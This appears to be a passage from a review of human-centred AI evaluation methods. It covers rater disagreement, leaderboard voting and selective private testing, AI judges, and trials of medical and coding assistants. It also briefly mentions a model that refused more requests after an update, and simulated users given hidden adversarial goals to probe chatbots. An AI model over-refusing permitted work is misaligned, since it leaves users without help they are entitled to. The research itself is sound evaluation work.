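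Some disagreement between raters comes from how the question is asked. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates differences of interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effects of a forced choice. Two raters may both think that a sarcastic remark could reasonably count as toxic or as harmless. If they have to choose, one may pick "toxic" and the other "harmless", even though they hold the same opinion. The paper recommends letting raters tick every option they consider reasonable. Asking the same rater twice also helps to detect carelessness, since a careless rater will often change the answer and one with a firm standard will not.

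### Whose judgement the label records

If raters differ in their values, it matters whom researchers recruit. The DICES datasets of 2023 were an early attempt to measure this. In the smaller one, 123 people of varied backgrounds all labelled the same 350 conversations. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reuses this dataset. Jafari and colleagues cite the dataset's main result, that demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety.

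PRISM, a 2024 dataset, is less suitable for comparing ratings between groups. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that it assigned only one participant to each conversation. When two groups give different ratings, the difference may therefore come from the people or from what they talked about.

More recent studies find differences between groups of raters, but the size of those differences depends on the question. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated how harmful AI-generated images were on a scale from 0 to 4. When they judged the harm to themselves, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. The averages for the three generations of raters were almost identical. When the same people estimated the harm to others, the gap between Black and White raters shrank from 0.43 to 0.20, and the gap between women and men from 0.23 to 0.09.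 *Just a strange pic* (2025) likewise reports that men's ratings of harm to themselves and to others were further apart than women's. Some of the difference between groups therefore comes from how the images affect the raters themselves, and asking about "people in general" partly hides it.

Raters from outside a targeted group may miss harm that its members see, or see harm that they don't, depending on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders more often missed harm in content about Asian people, but more often saw harm that insiders didn't in content about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. Raters' political views also matter, more for some labels than for others. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, the association with raters' ideology was 0.27 for "speculation" and 0.17 for "hate speech", on a scale from 0 to 1.

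In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), 109 US raters agreed very little on the harms in fictional scenarios (average reliability 0.07), but the researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups. Black and Asian raters each made up 12% of the sample, or about 13 people, so the study could have missed all but large differences. Still, it shows that strong disagreement between raters need not correspond to demographic differences.

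A majority vote discards information about who disagreed. If eight raters pass a joke and the two who belong to the group it mocks flag it, the joke is labelled "safe", just as it would be if two inattentive raters had clicked the wrong button. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes majority voting as a main way minority views disappear from datasets. X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, uses a different rule. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), its algorithm infers each rater's outlook from past ratings and treats a note as helpful when people with different outlooks rate it well. That rule suits corrections meant for everyone, but it would work poorly for a joke that harms one group, because people outside the group could prevent a warning. Publishing every rater's label, with relevant background information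 where privacy permits, lets data users choose how to combine the labels.

### More raters or more answers

Averaging does remove random error, and a standard formula gives the number of raters needed. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the average of k raters has this reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*PainterBench* (2026) uses the formula to plan ratings of drawings, with a target of 0.75. It estimates r = 0.39 for creativity from earlier data, so five raters are enough. For the psychiatrists, whose overall ICC was 0.27, the same target requires nine raters, and for the boundaries criterion, with an ICC of 0.087, it requires 32. An average from 32 psychiatrists would be stable, but it would still be a compromise between incompatible standards, and a panel with a different mix of opinions would produce a different average.

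On a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per answer means rating fewer answers. Pandita and colleagues studied this trade-off by simulation. They resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one that matched human raters and one with 30% of its responses randomly changed, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart. On the DICES conversations, comparing average ratings took 1,000 ratings and worked best with 100 raters for each of 10 conversations. Comparing majority labels took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters for each of 125 conversations. On a dataset of toxic comments, however, majority labels worked best with one rater for each of 2,500 comments.

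Evaluators who want to measure the spread of opinion should usually recruit more raters, while those who need only a majority label may do better with more items. The usual three to five raters are a weak compromise for contested questions. But ten conversations can't represent everything people ask a chatbot, however many raters read them, and a simulation that resamples those conversations understates this problem.

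Pandita and colleagues also found that many studies are probably too small because they are planned as if every rating were independent. One strict rater may label twenty comments, and all twenty labels then share that rater's bias. When the simulation included this shared bias, the number of ratings needed for majority labels on the toxic comments rose from 500 to 2,500.

### From votes to a leaderboard

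LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known ranking based on pairwise votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Simply counting wins would favour models that faced weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If A beats B in 60% of votes, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 69% of votes against it, even if voters have never compared the two. The published scores are on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes.

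According to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, this works only if the comparisons are an unbiased sample, preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), and a chain of comparisons links all the models. The formula also has no term for the voter, so the ranking can depend on who takes part, as it did with the confident and hesitant writers.

Jha tested how much the choice of raters matters, using a dataset in which both experts and ordinary crowdworkers had compared answers from six models. On items where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. Jha calculates that this was partly luck. With ten models spread over the same range, changing the group of raters would have an 86% chance of changing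 at least one model's rank, and with twenty models a change would be almost certain. A leaderboard can therefore get the broad order right even when individual votes and the order of closely ranked models are unreliable. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, the order of five to seven systems became stable with 100 to 200 raters, but small differences in score remained uncertain.

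Voters may also reward the wrong qualities. Surge AI, a company that sells human data labelling and so has an interest in criticising free public votes, reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says that voters prefer confident, heavily formatted answers to correct ones. In one example, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold type and emojis. The 52% is one company's opinion of a sample it chose, but concern about the length of answers is widespread. *InclusionMed* notes that HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length, though this adjustment corrects automated graders and so is only indirect evidence about human voters.

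Flattery is harder to detect because the voter usually wrote the question, and a vote doesn't show whether an answer was correct or just agreed with the voter. Experts don't judge flattery very consistently either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, agreement (kappa) between two experts was 0.80 on how soothing a reply was, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user.

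Singh and colleagues mainly criticise LMArena for letting large companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

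In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replies that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It says the two scores had overlapping margins of error, and that the claimed gain of 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary setting. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It promises to mark scores as provisional after heavy private testing, until 2,000 new votes have come in.

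The operators are right about the simulation. The paper gives two conflicting results for it, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. But their point about margins of error doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer with many entries can exploit noise. With margins as wide as in the demonstration, the luckiest of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high. An equal number of new votes would halve that error, so the operators' remedy is sensible.

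If developers select a version because it suits Arena voters, new votes don't correct for that selection. LMArena regards the practice as helping developers find their best model. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objects that unpublished scores encourage companies to game the ranking and hide useful information about how their other versions did. Whether the practice is harmful depends on whether votes reflect quality, so the evidence on style matters more than the dispute over 11 or 100 points.

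Part of the dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues put the share of Arena data that went to fully open-source models at 8.9%, and LMArena countered that open models account for 40.9%. LMArena's figure includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. Singh and colleagues list these separately at 29.7%, so their total for both groups is 38.6%.

### AI models as raters

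Grading thousands of answers against tens of thousands of criteria is too much work for physicians, so an AI model usually does it. Researchers check this "judge" by having people rate a sample of the same answers. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separately tests whether the judge ranks the answers in the same order as people do, whether it gives the same scores, and whether it is systematically more lenient. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do would pass the first test and fail the other two, so researchers could still use it to rank chatbots, but not to decide whether one is safe enough.

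The results of these checks often look good. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, three AI judges applied 1,797 criteria and produced average scores within 3% of one another. The judges agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. HealthBench's original AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed among themselves.

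However, matching a noisy human label is a weak test of an AI judge. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one label and compare the judge with that, which is easier to match than any single person's rating. Suppose individual raters correlate with each other at 0.40. A single rater will then correlate at about 0.55 with the average of five others, because averaging removes some of their random error. An AI judge exactly as good as one human rater would also score about 0.55, and would wrongly seem better than humans if compared with the 0.40 between individual raters.

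He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in software engineering. When human raters disagreed about descriptions of code changes, GPT-4's agreement with their combined label was 0.63, while their agreement with each other was 0.40. Comparing each human with the combined label of the others raised the human figure to 0.57, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

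Selecting disputed items creates a second illusion, because agreement will be low on items chosen because raters disagreed about them. To show this, He and colleagues put a human in the AI's place on disputed code summaries, and this human appeared to beat the others by an even larger margin than GPT-4-turbo had. Over all items, the human baseline was higher than the best AI judge from the original studies in all nine comparisons, although the difference for code readability could be chance. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges brought no consistent improvement. The same statistical problem applies to judging medical advice, although the task is different.

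*JHealthBench-L* reports agreement on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Its main AI grader scored 0.851 against the final labels. The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, but only 0.756 against each other. The comparison with the final labels favours the physicians, because those labels were based on their own judgements. A fair test would compare the AI and an additional physician with labels that neither had influenced.

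An AI rater can also seem to catch up with humans because the humans agree less with each other. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and an AI wrote rubrics for ranking the same AI-written medical notes. In the first four experiments, clinicians' rankings agreed better with each other than with the AI's, but in the last three, they agreed with the AI's at least as well. The AI's rubrics had improved slightly, but the notes had also become so uniformly good that they were harder to rank, and agreement between clinicians fell. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether an AI can replace human raters. It warns that a model answering at random can pass when agreement among humans is below 0.1, and recommends using the test only when agreement is above 0.2.

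An AI judge can also agree with some people more than others. Jha found that three AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of items, depending on the judge. Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may all miss the same things. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 AI models rated how harmful stereotypes were. Their ratings of the same item had an average spread of 0.61 points, compared with 1.00 for people's ratings. If people's ratings vary because they experience harm differently, a panel of AI judges will underestimate that variation.

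All these checks assume that the human labels come from humans. Online raters can paste each item into a chatbot and submit its verdict, just as members of a trial's control group can secretly use AI. Suppose an AI judge agrees with genuine human labels 70% of the time, and a third of the raters secretly use that same model. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same item, measured agreement rises to 80% even though the judge hasn't improved. Agreement among the raters also rises, so high agreement, usually a sign of careful work, becomes misleading. Secret use is difficult to detect in rating studies because clicks, unlike essays, have no writing style to examine. Researchers can check for it by having a subsample rated under supervision and comparing the results, which is affordable for a few hundred items.

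## Controlled experiments with people who use AI

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what people do with a chatbot's advice, which ratings can't show. The trial involved 1,298 adults in the UK and comes close to answering the health ministry's question.

### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

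Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about complaints a person might notice at home, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action out of five: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Every scenario contained irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out the ones that mattered.

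The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each handled at most two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 responses.

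When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and below 44.2%. The paper's abstract describes both of these results as no better than the control group's, which understates how much worse chatbot users did at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. If about a third of chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group did.

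The researchers found no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group on the course of action. By the formula given earlier, 600 responses per group can reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, or slightly more here because most participants answered twice. The study could therefore have missed a chatbot that improved decisions by 4 or 5 points. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

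The table shows where the information about conditions was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second is largely due to participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. One deliberately withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

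The drop from the second row to the third happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. One model recommended calling part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two people given the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages and received opposite advice, quoted in the New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). GPT-4o told one participant, who described a sudden headache, a stiff neck and an aversion to light, to go to the emergency room. It told the other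 to rest in a dark room and consider taking a painkiller.

The usual tests, which don't involve real people, would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to how well real people named conditions.

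A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covering 106 experiments, shows the tendency noted earlier. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something were more likely to benefit. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems in them had little in common with today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues' participants did worse than that average at naming medical conditions, falling behind both the models alone and the people who had no chatbot.

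### Newer models and real symptoms

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time all three models were out of date. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit. Participants were also responding to scenarios, so they didn't feel the fear and pain of being ill, which might make people more or less careful.

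*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a somewhat newer system on real complaints. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In the basic version, users led the conversation, as they do with most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two worked through the questions medical students learn to ask, and two made up their own.

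The researchers checked the lists using 517 cases in which a participant had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Doctors judged whether each list of up to five conditions contained that diagnosis. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard medical questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot was also more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, though these doctors couldn't ask questions.

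This is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce the loss of information between patient and model by asking about symptoms that people may not know are important. The trial provides no evidence about the later loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what users did after reading it. It also had no group without AI. A ministry that adopted an interviewing chatbot because of these results would still not know whether patients would go to hospital when they should.

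### Software developers with and without AI

Professionals doing familiar tasks might use AI more effectively than worried patients. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

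The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did the researchers decide at random whether AI was allowed for that task. This order prevents the AI from influencing what counts as a task. In earlier experiments that counted lines of code or submitted changes, AI could raise the count simply by producing longer code. The result is a percentage change in working time:

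change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time they took by 24%, and after the study they believed the saving had been 20%. But the measured times were 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. Several were specific to the setting, and they warn against concluding that AI is useless to programmers or that later models would not help. The developers used AI tools from the first half of 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, which fewer than half of them had used before. The 39-point gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is more likely to matter for other evaluations,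 because many of them rely on asking users whether an AI helped.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the estimated change in working time with AI was −18% for the original developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

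METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote that they left out tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20.

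This probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose that all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 10% on three-quarters of them and by 60% on the rest. The overall saving is 22.5%. If the developer withholds every task in the second group, the researchers measure a saving of 10%.

The argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first experiment they were badly wrong about its overall effect. But they don't have to estimate the size of the saving correctly for the bias to arise. AI only has to help more with the tasks they withhold than with the ones they submit, which is plausible when someone expects to save 18 hours. METR therefore treats its estimates as a probable lower bound on the time saved.

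Other flaws in the data are harder to correct for. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR is considering several other designs, each with drawbacks. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent developers from withholding any, but would lose the realism that distinguished the first study. METR could also have each developer use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they include, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the comparison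 would be less precise.

The organisation also plans to use records of real work, tests of AI agents working alone, and questionnaires. It has since tried a questionnaire, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated how much more valuable AI made their work and how much faster they worked with it. These can differ a lot. For example, someone may use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but nobody would have built it without AI because it wasn't worth a week's work.

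The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in value was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR has reservations about these figures because only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and because its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

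The median respondent estimated that, as of March 2025, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR measured a slowdown among its 16 developers during the same period. The two groups did different work, and value is not the same as speed, so both results could be correct. But the survey can't settle the question that the second experiment left open, because respondents were estimating AI's effect on their own work, and estimates of that kind proved wrong in the first experiment.

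### Nine difficulties and their remedies

Many researchers have run into similar problems. The interviews with 16 practitioners mentioned earlier covered 16 studies, six of them on biology. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, group the problems the practitioners described into nine difficulties and match them with remedies. Most remedies help with more than one difficulty, and the table lists the most direct ones.

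| Difficulty | What goes wrong | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | A study can cover only a few of the ways to reach a goal, so finding no effect in one says little about the others | Shared libraries of tasks, with experts judging how realistic they are |
| Choosing the control condition | Some control groups have a search engine, others have different software or a human expert | Agreed control conditions for common settings |
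| Recruitment | The people of interest are too expensive or impossible to recruit, so law students stand in for lawyers | Studying real product launches that reach some users earlier than others |
| Skill with AI | Beginners may get little out of a tool that practised users find helpful | Measuring skill beforehand, balancing it between groups, offering training |
| Changes to the model | The provider updates the AI during the study | Access to a fixed version, guaranteed by the provider |
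| Contact between groups | Control participants use AI secretly or pick up tips | Restricted laptops, separate schedules, an amnesty for those who admit it |
| Expectations | Participants know whether they have the AI and may behave accordingly | Hiding the groups from those who score the results, further analysis afterwards |
| Documentation | Companies keep details secret for commercial or security reasons | Full details for selected reviewers, a summary for everyone else |
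| Interpretation | Readers apply the result to later models and more experienced users | Standard tasks and clearly stated comparisons |

Paskov and colleagues regard only one of the nine, changes to the model, as specific to language models. One practitioner described a model that refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. An update compromises the comparison between groups if it reaches only some participants, but not if it reaches everyone at the same time.

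Participants' expectations are the hardest problem to correct for. A drug trial can give the control group a placebo, but there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Bean and colleagues could hide which of the three models participants were using, but the control group knew it had none. Later analysis can't show what people would have done with different expectations. In METR's first experiment, though, developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down, so high expectations don't guarantee a good result.

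The amnesty is more practical. After the study, control participants can admit to having used AI without losing their pay, and the researchers can exclude their data. If the researchers pay for good results, control participants have more reason to cheat, but without such rewards they may not try as hard as they would in real life. Excluding the people who confess can also bias the results, because they may differ from those who followed the rules.

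The list of nine problems does not fully cover people who refuse to work without AI. They fit partly under recruitment and partly under the choice of control condition, but none of the remedies in the table would change their minds. Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, just as METR's second experiment was starting. The interviews may have missed other problems too, since only 16 of the 53 experts approached took part, and only one of the 16 worked at an AI company.

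### Strict statistics or close observation

Researchers disagree about how to respond to small samples and varied participants, and one approach is to demand stronger evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes 33 recommendations about what to measure, how to establish that the AI caused the effect, how widely the result applies, statistics and openness about methods. They include the 0.5% significance threshold for new claims. Results that miss this threshold can still be evidence. The paper also recommends reporting the exact p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect) and grading the evidence from "suggestive" to "very strong".

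The choice of threshold matters for the studies above. The control group's advantage at naming conditions in Bean and colleagues' study passes easily, with a p-value below 0.1%. METR's 19% slowdown has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, or a p-value of roughly 3%, so it meets the conventional 5% threshold but would count only as suggestive under the guidelines. That label seems right for a surprising result from 16 people, and METR's later estimates, though for newer tools, point to a speedup.

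The guidelines also contain a template for reporting results. A claim should name the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, what the comparison group had, and the period. "Chatbots don't help patients" doesn't follow the template. A version that does is "Among UK adults who worked through written scenarios in autumn 2024, access to one of three chatbots lowered the odds of naming a relevant condition, compared with using their usual sources." A ministry could see from this version that the evidence doesn't cover current models or people who are actually ill.

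Openness has four levels: researchers disclose what they did, share their data and materials, have someone else verify them, and finally have others repeat the analysis or the study. Disclosure alone is useful. Bean and colleagues registered their plan in advance and reported where they departed from it. For example, they reported changing their rule for when to stop collecting data when technical faults forced them to replace 98 participants.

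The guidelines are demanding, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. It also argues against adopting only some of them, because a large sample can't make up for a badly chosen measure.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reject formal hypothesis testing for studies of this kind. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. All ten had internet access, and five also had an OpenAI model. Everyone attempted the same standard, harmless procedure over several days while staff watched. One person in the internet-only group and three in the AI group completed it at the first attempt. Counting second attempts, the totals were three and four.

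These numbers are very weak evidence about whether AI helped. If it made no difference, a gap as wide as one against three would still occur about half the time. Staff also gave hints to participants who were stuck, which makes the comparison even less reliable. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study is too small for statistical conclusions. They argue that significance tests would not be sensible because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail what people do at each step, including their mistakes.

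Their observations support part of this argument. In early trials with a version that could see and speak, the AI repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The model in the main study was more dependable, but its long answers slowed people down. Developers can act immediately on these findings, which they could not have learned from a pass or fail mark.

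The rest of the argument is less convincing. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, and doctors run large trials because patients vary. The paper concedes that, other things being equal, a larger study is better. It also says that regulators don't currently need a single yes or no from such studies, but a company deciding whether to release a model has to make that choice. Observation can show how an AI helps or misleads people, but anyone weighing the benefit against the risk needs to know how often it does each.

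A large trial can combine statistics with close reading. Bean and colleagues had 2,400 responses for the statistics, and the 30 conversations they read closely suggested why the results were so poor. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the long term. Because a large study takes weeks or months and can't be repeated for every new model, they propose running one or more, finding exactly where AI makes a difference, and turning those points into an automated test for later models.

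### Comparing people with this model and the next

Experiments without an AI-free group avoid the problem that METR ran into. *Cyborg evals* (2026), an online essay, proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. It likens programmers used to working without AI to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is in limited supply and which some scientific instruments need because newer steel is slightly radioactive. A programmer who has relied on AI for two years may now be slower without it than in 2024, so a comparison with AI-free work would exaggerate the benefit.

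The proposed design is easier to carry out because nobody has to give up AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part or hold back tasks. The result is also useful to companies that already use one model, since they usually want to know whether the next is worth paying for. In a similar experiment by Breda and colleagues, everyone had a chatbot and only the version differed.

However, the difference between two consecutive models is likely to be smaller than that between AI and no AI, and detecting a smaller difference requires a larger sample. In the earlier example, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points would take about 1,500 people per group. Participants may also be used to the old model and need time to learn how the new one behaves, so a study on the day of release could underestimate the new model.

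Researchers could link several comparisons to estimate a longer trend. If each of three new models cuts working time by 20% compared with the one before, the time falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of what it was. Errors also accumulate, so if the three comparisons are independent and equally precise, the uncertainty of the total is about 1.7 times that of each one. This method also assumes that people keep doing the same work, but they may well take on different tasks as the models improve.

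*Cyborg evals* suggests adding the AI on its own as a further condition, to see how much the person still contributes. In chess, its example, teams of people and computers beat computers alone between 2005 and 2007 but have had no advantage since 2017. The essay lists many existing tests that would suit such comparisons, including forecasting, games and rebuilding existing software, but none had published scores for people working with AI.

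The design suits software development, where work without AI is becoming rare. It can't replace a control group in every evaluation, because a new chatbot may be better than the last one but worse than the website patients would otherwise use. Bean and colleagues recruited a control group without difficulty in 2024, although AI in search engines would now make it harder to keep such a group from using AI.

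### Consent and the limits of testing on people

All these experiments need participants' consent, and in medicine and biology an ethics committee normally has to approve the plan. A committee at the University of Oxford approved Bean and colleagues' trial, and a review board at Los Alamos approved the laboratory study. Participants in both gave informed consent. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal review even where the law doesn't require it, as may be true of US research without federal funding.

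The need for consent limits what researchers can learn. They have to tell participants about the AI, which creates the expectations that Paskov and colleagues describe, and accept refusals, even from the people who would have gained most. Higher pay, which METR is considering, would bring some of these people back, but Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against paying so much that people feel unable to say no. That pressure would matter little for an afternoon of programming without AI, but it would be a serious concern for a patient with chest pain.

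Researchers can avoid some risks by replacing the dangerous part of a situation. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios so that bad advice couldn't harm anyone. The laboratory team chose a procedure that was harmless even if it went wrong, and watched the participants throughout. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers studying misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they have to use students or professionals, whose motives are different.

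Breda and colleagues let people with real symptoms talk to the chatbot. This was defensible because participants remained free to see a doctor, and many did. It would not be defensible to randomly assign people with a suspected heart attack to a chatbot or an ambulance. Doctors accept random assignment only when they don't know which option is better for the patient, and in this case they know the ambulance is better.

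The same applies to people in a mental health crisis. The triage test of ChatGPT Health described earlier included written cases of patients with suicidal thoughts. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the chatbot showed its crisis message more often when the patient described no specific method than when they did, even though a specific method usually indicates greater danger. No ethics committee would let researchers look for this fault by leaving suicidal people alone with the chatbot. For the most dangerous situations, evaluators have to rely on written cases, simulated users, and records of what happened to people who turned to a chatbot on their own.

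## Simulated users and records of real use

Simulated users and records of real use are cheaper than a trial, so evaluators use them for much more than emergencies. But the simulated patients in the medical trial did not predict how real people would do, which is a reason for caution. Other studies from 2026 show in more detail where simulated users go wrong.

### Building a simulated user

A simulated user starts as a set of written instructions. For a health chatbot, they might contain a persona (a 58-year-old builder who dislikes doctors), a goal (to find out whether a painkiller will be enough) and hidden facts (the pain spreads to the left arm, which the builder mentions only if asked). The chatbot under test isn't given these instructions. The simulator writes an opening message, the chatbot replies, and the simulator uses the whole conversation to write its next message. This continues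 until the simulator ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a length limit.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a platform that tests chatbots with simulated users. Each simulated user has a persona, a hidden adversarial goal and instructions to probe for particular weaknesses. The same simulator talks to every chatbot, for at most six turns per scenario. Its messages depend on the chatbot's replies, so no two chatbots face exactly the same conversation.

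Most evaluators instruct an assistant model to play the user. It usually stays on task but writes like an assistant. A model trained instead on the users' half of real conversations writes more like a person, but often strays from what it was supposed to ask.

### Comparing simulated users with people

The ImpactBench team chose its simulator by having five internal experts rate the realism of six models without knowing which was which. Such ratings can identify the most convincing model, but Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* that judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns across many of them. For example, raters might find each polite, well-informed patient believable without noticing that the simulator produces no other kind.

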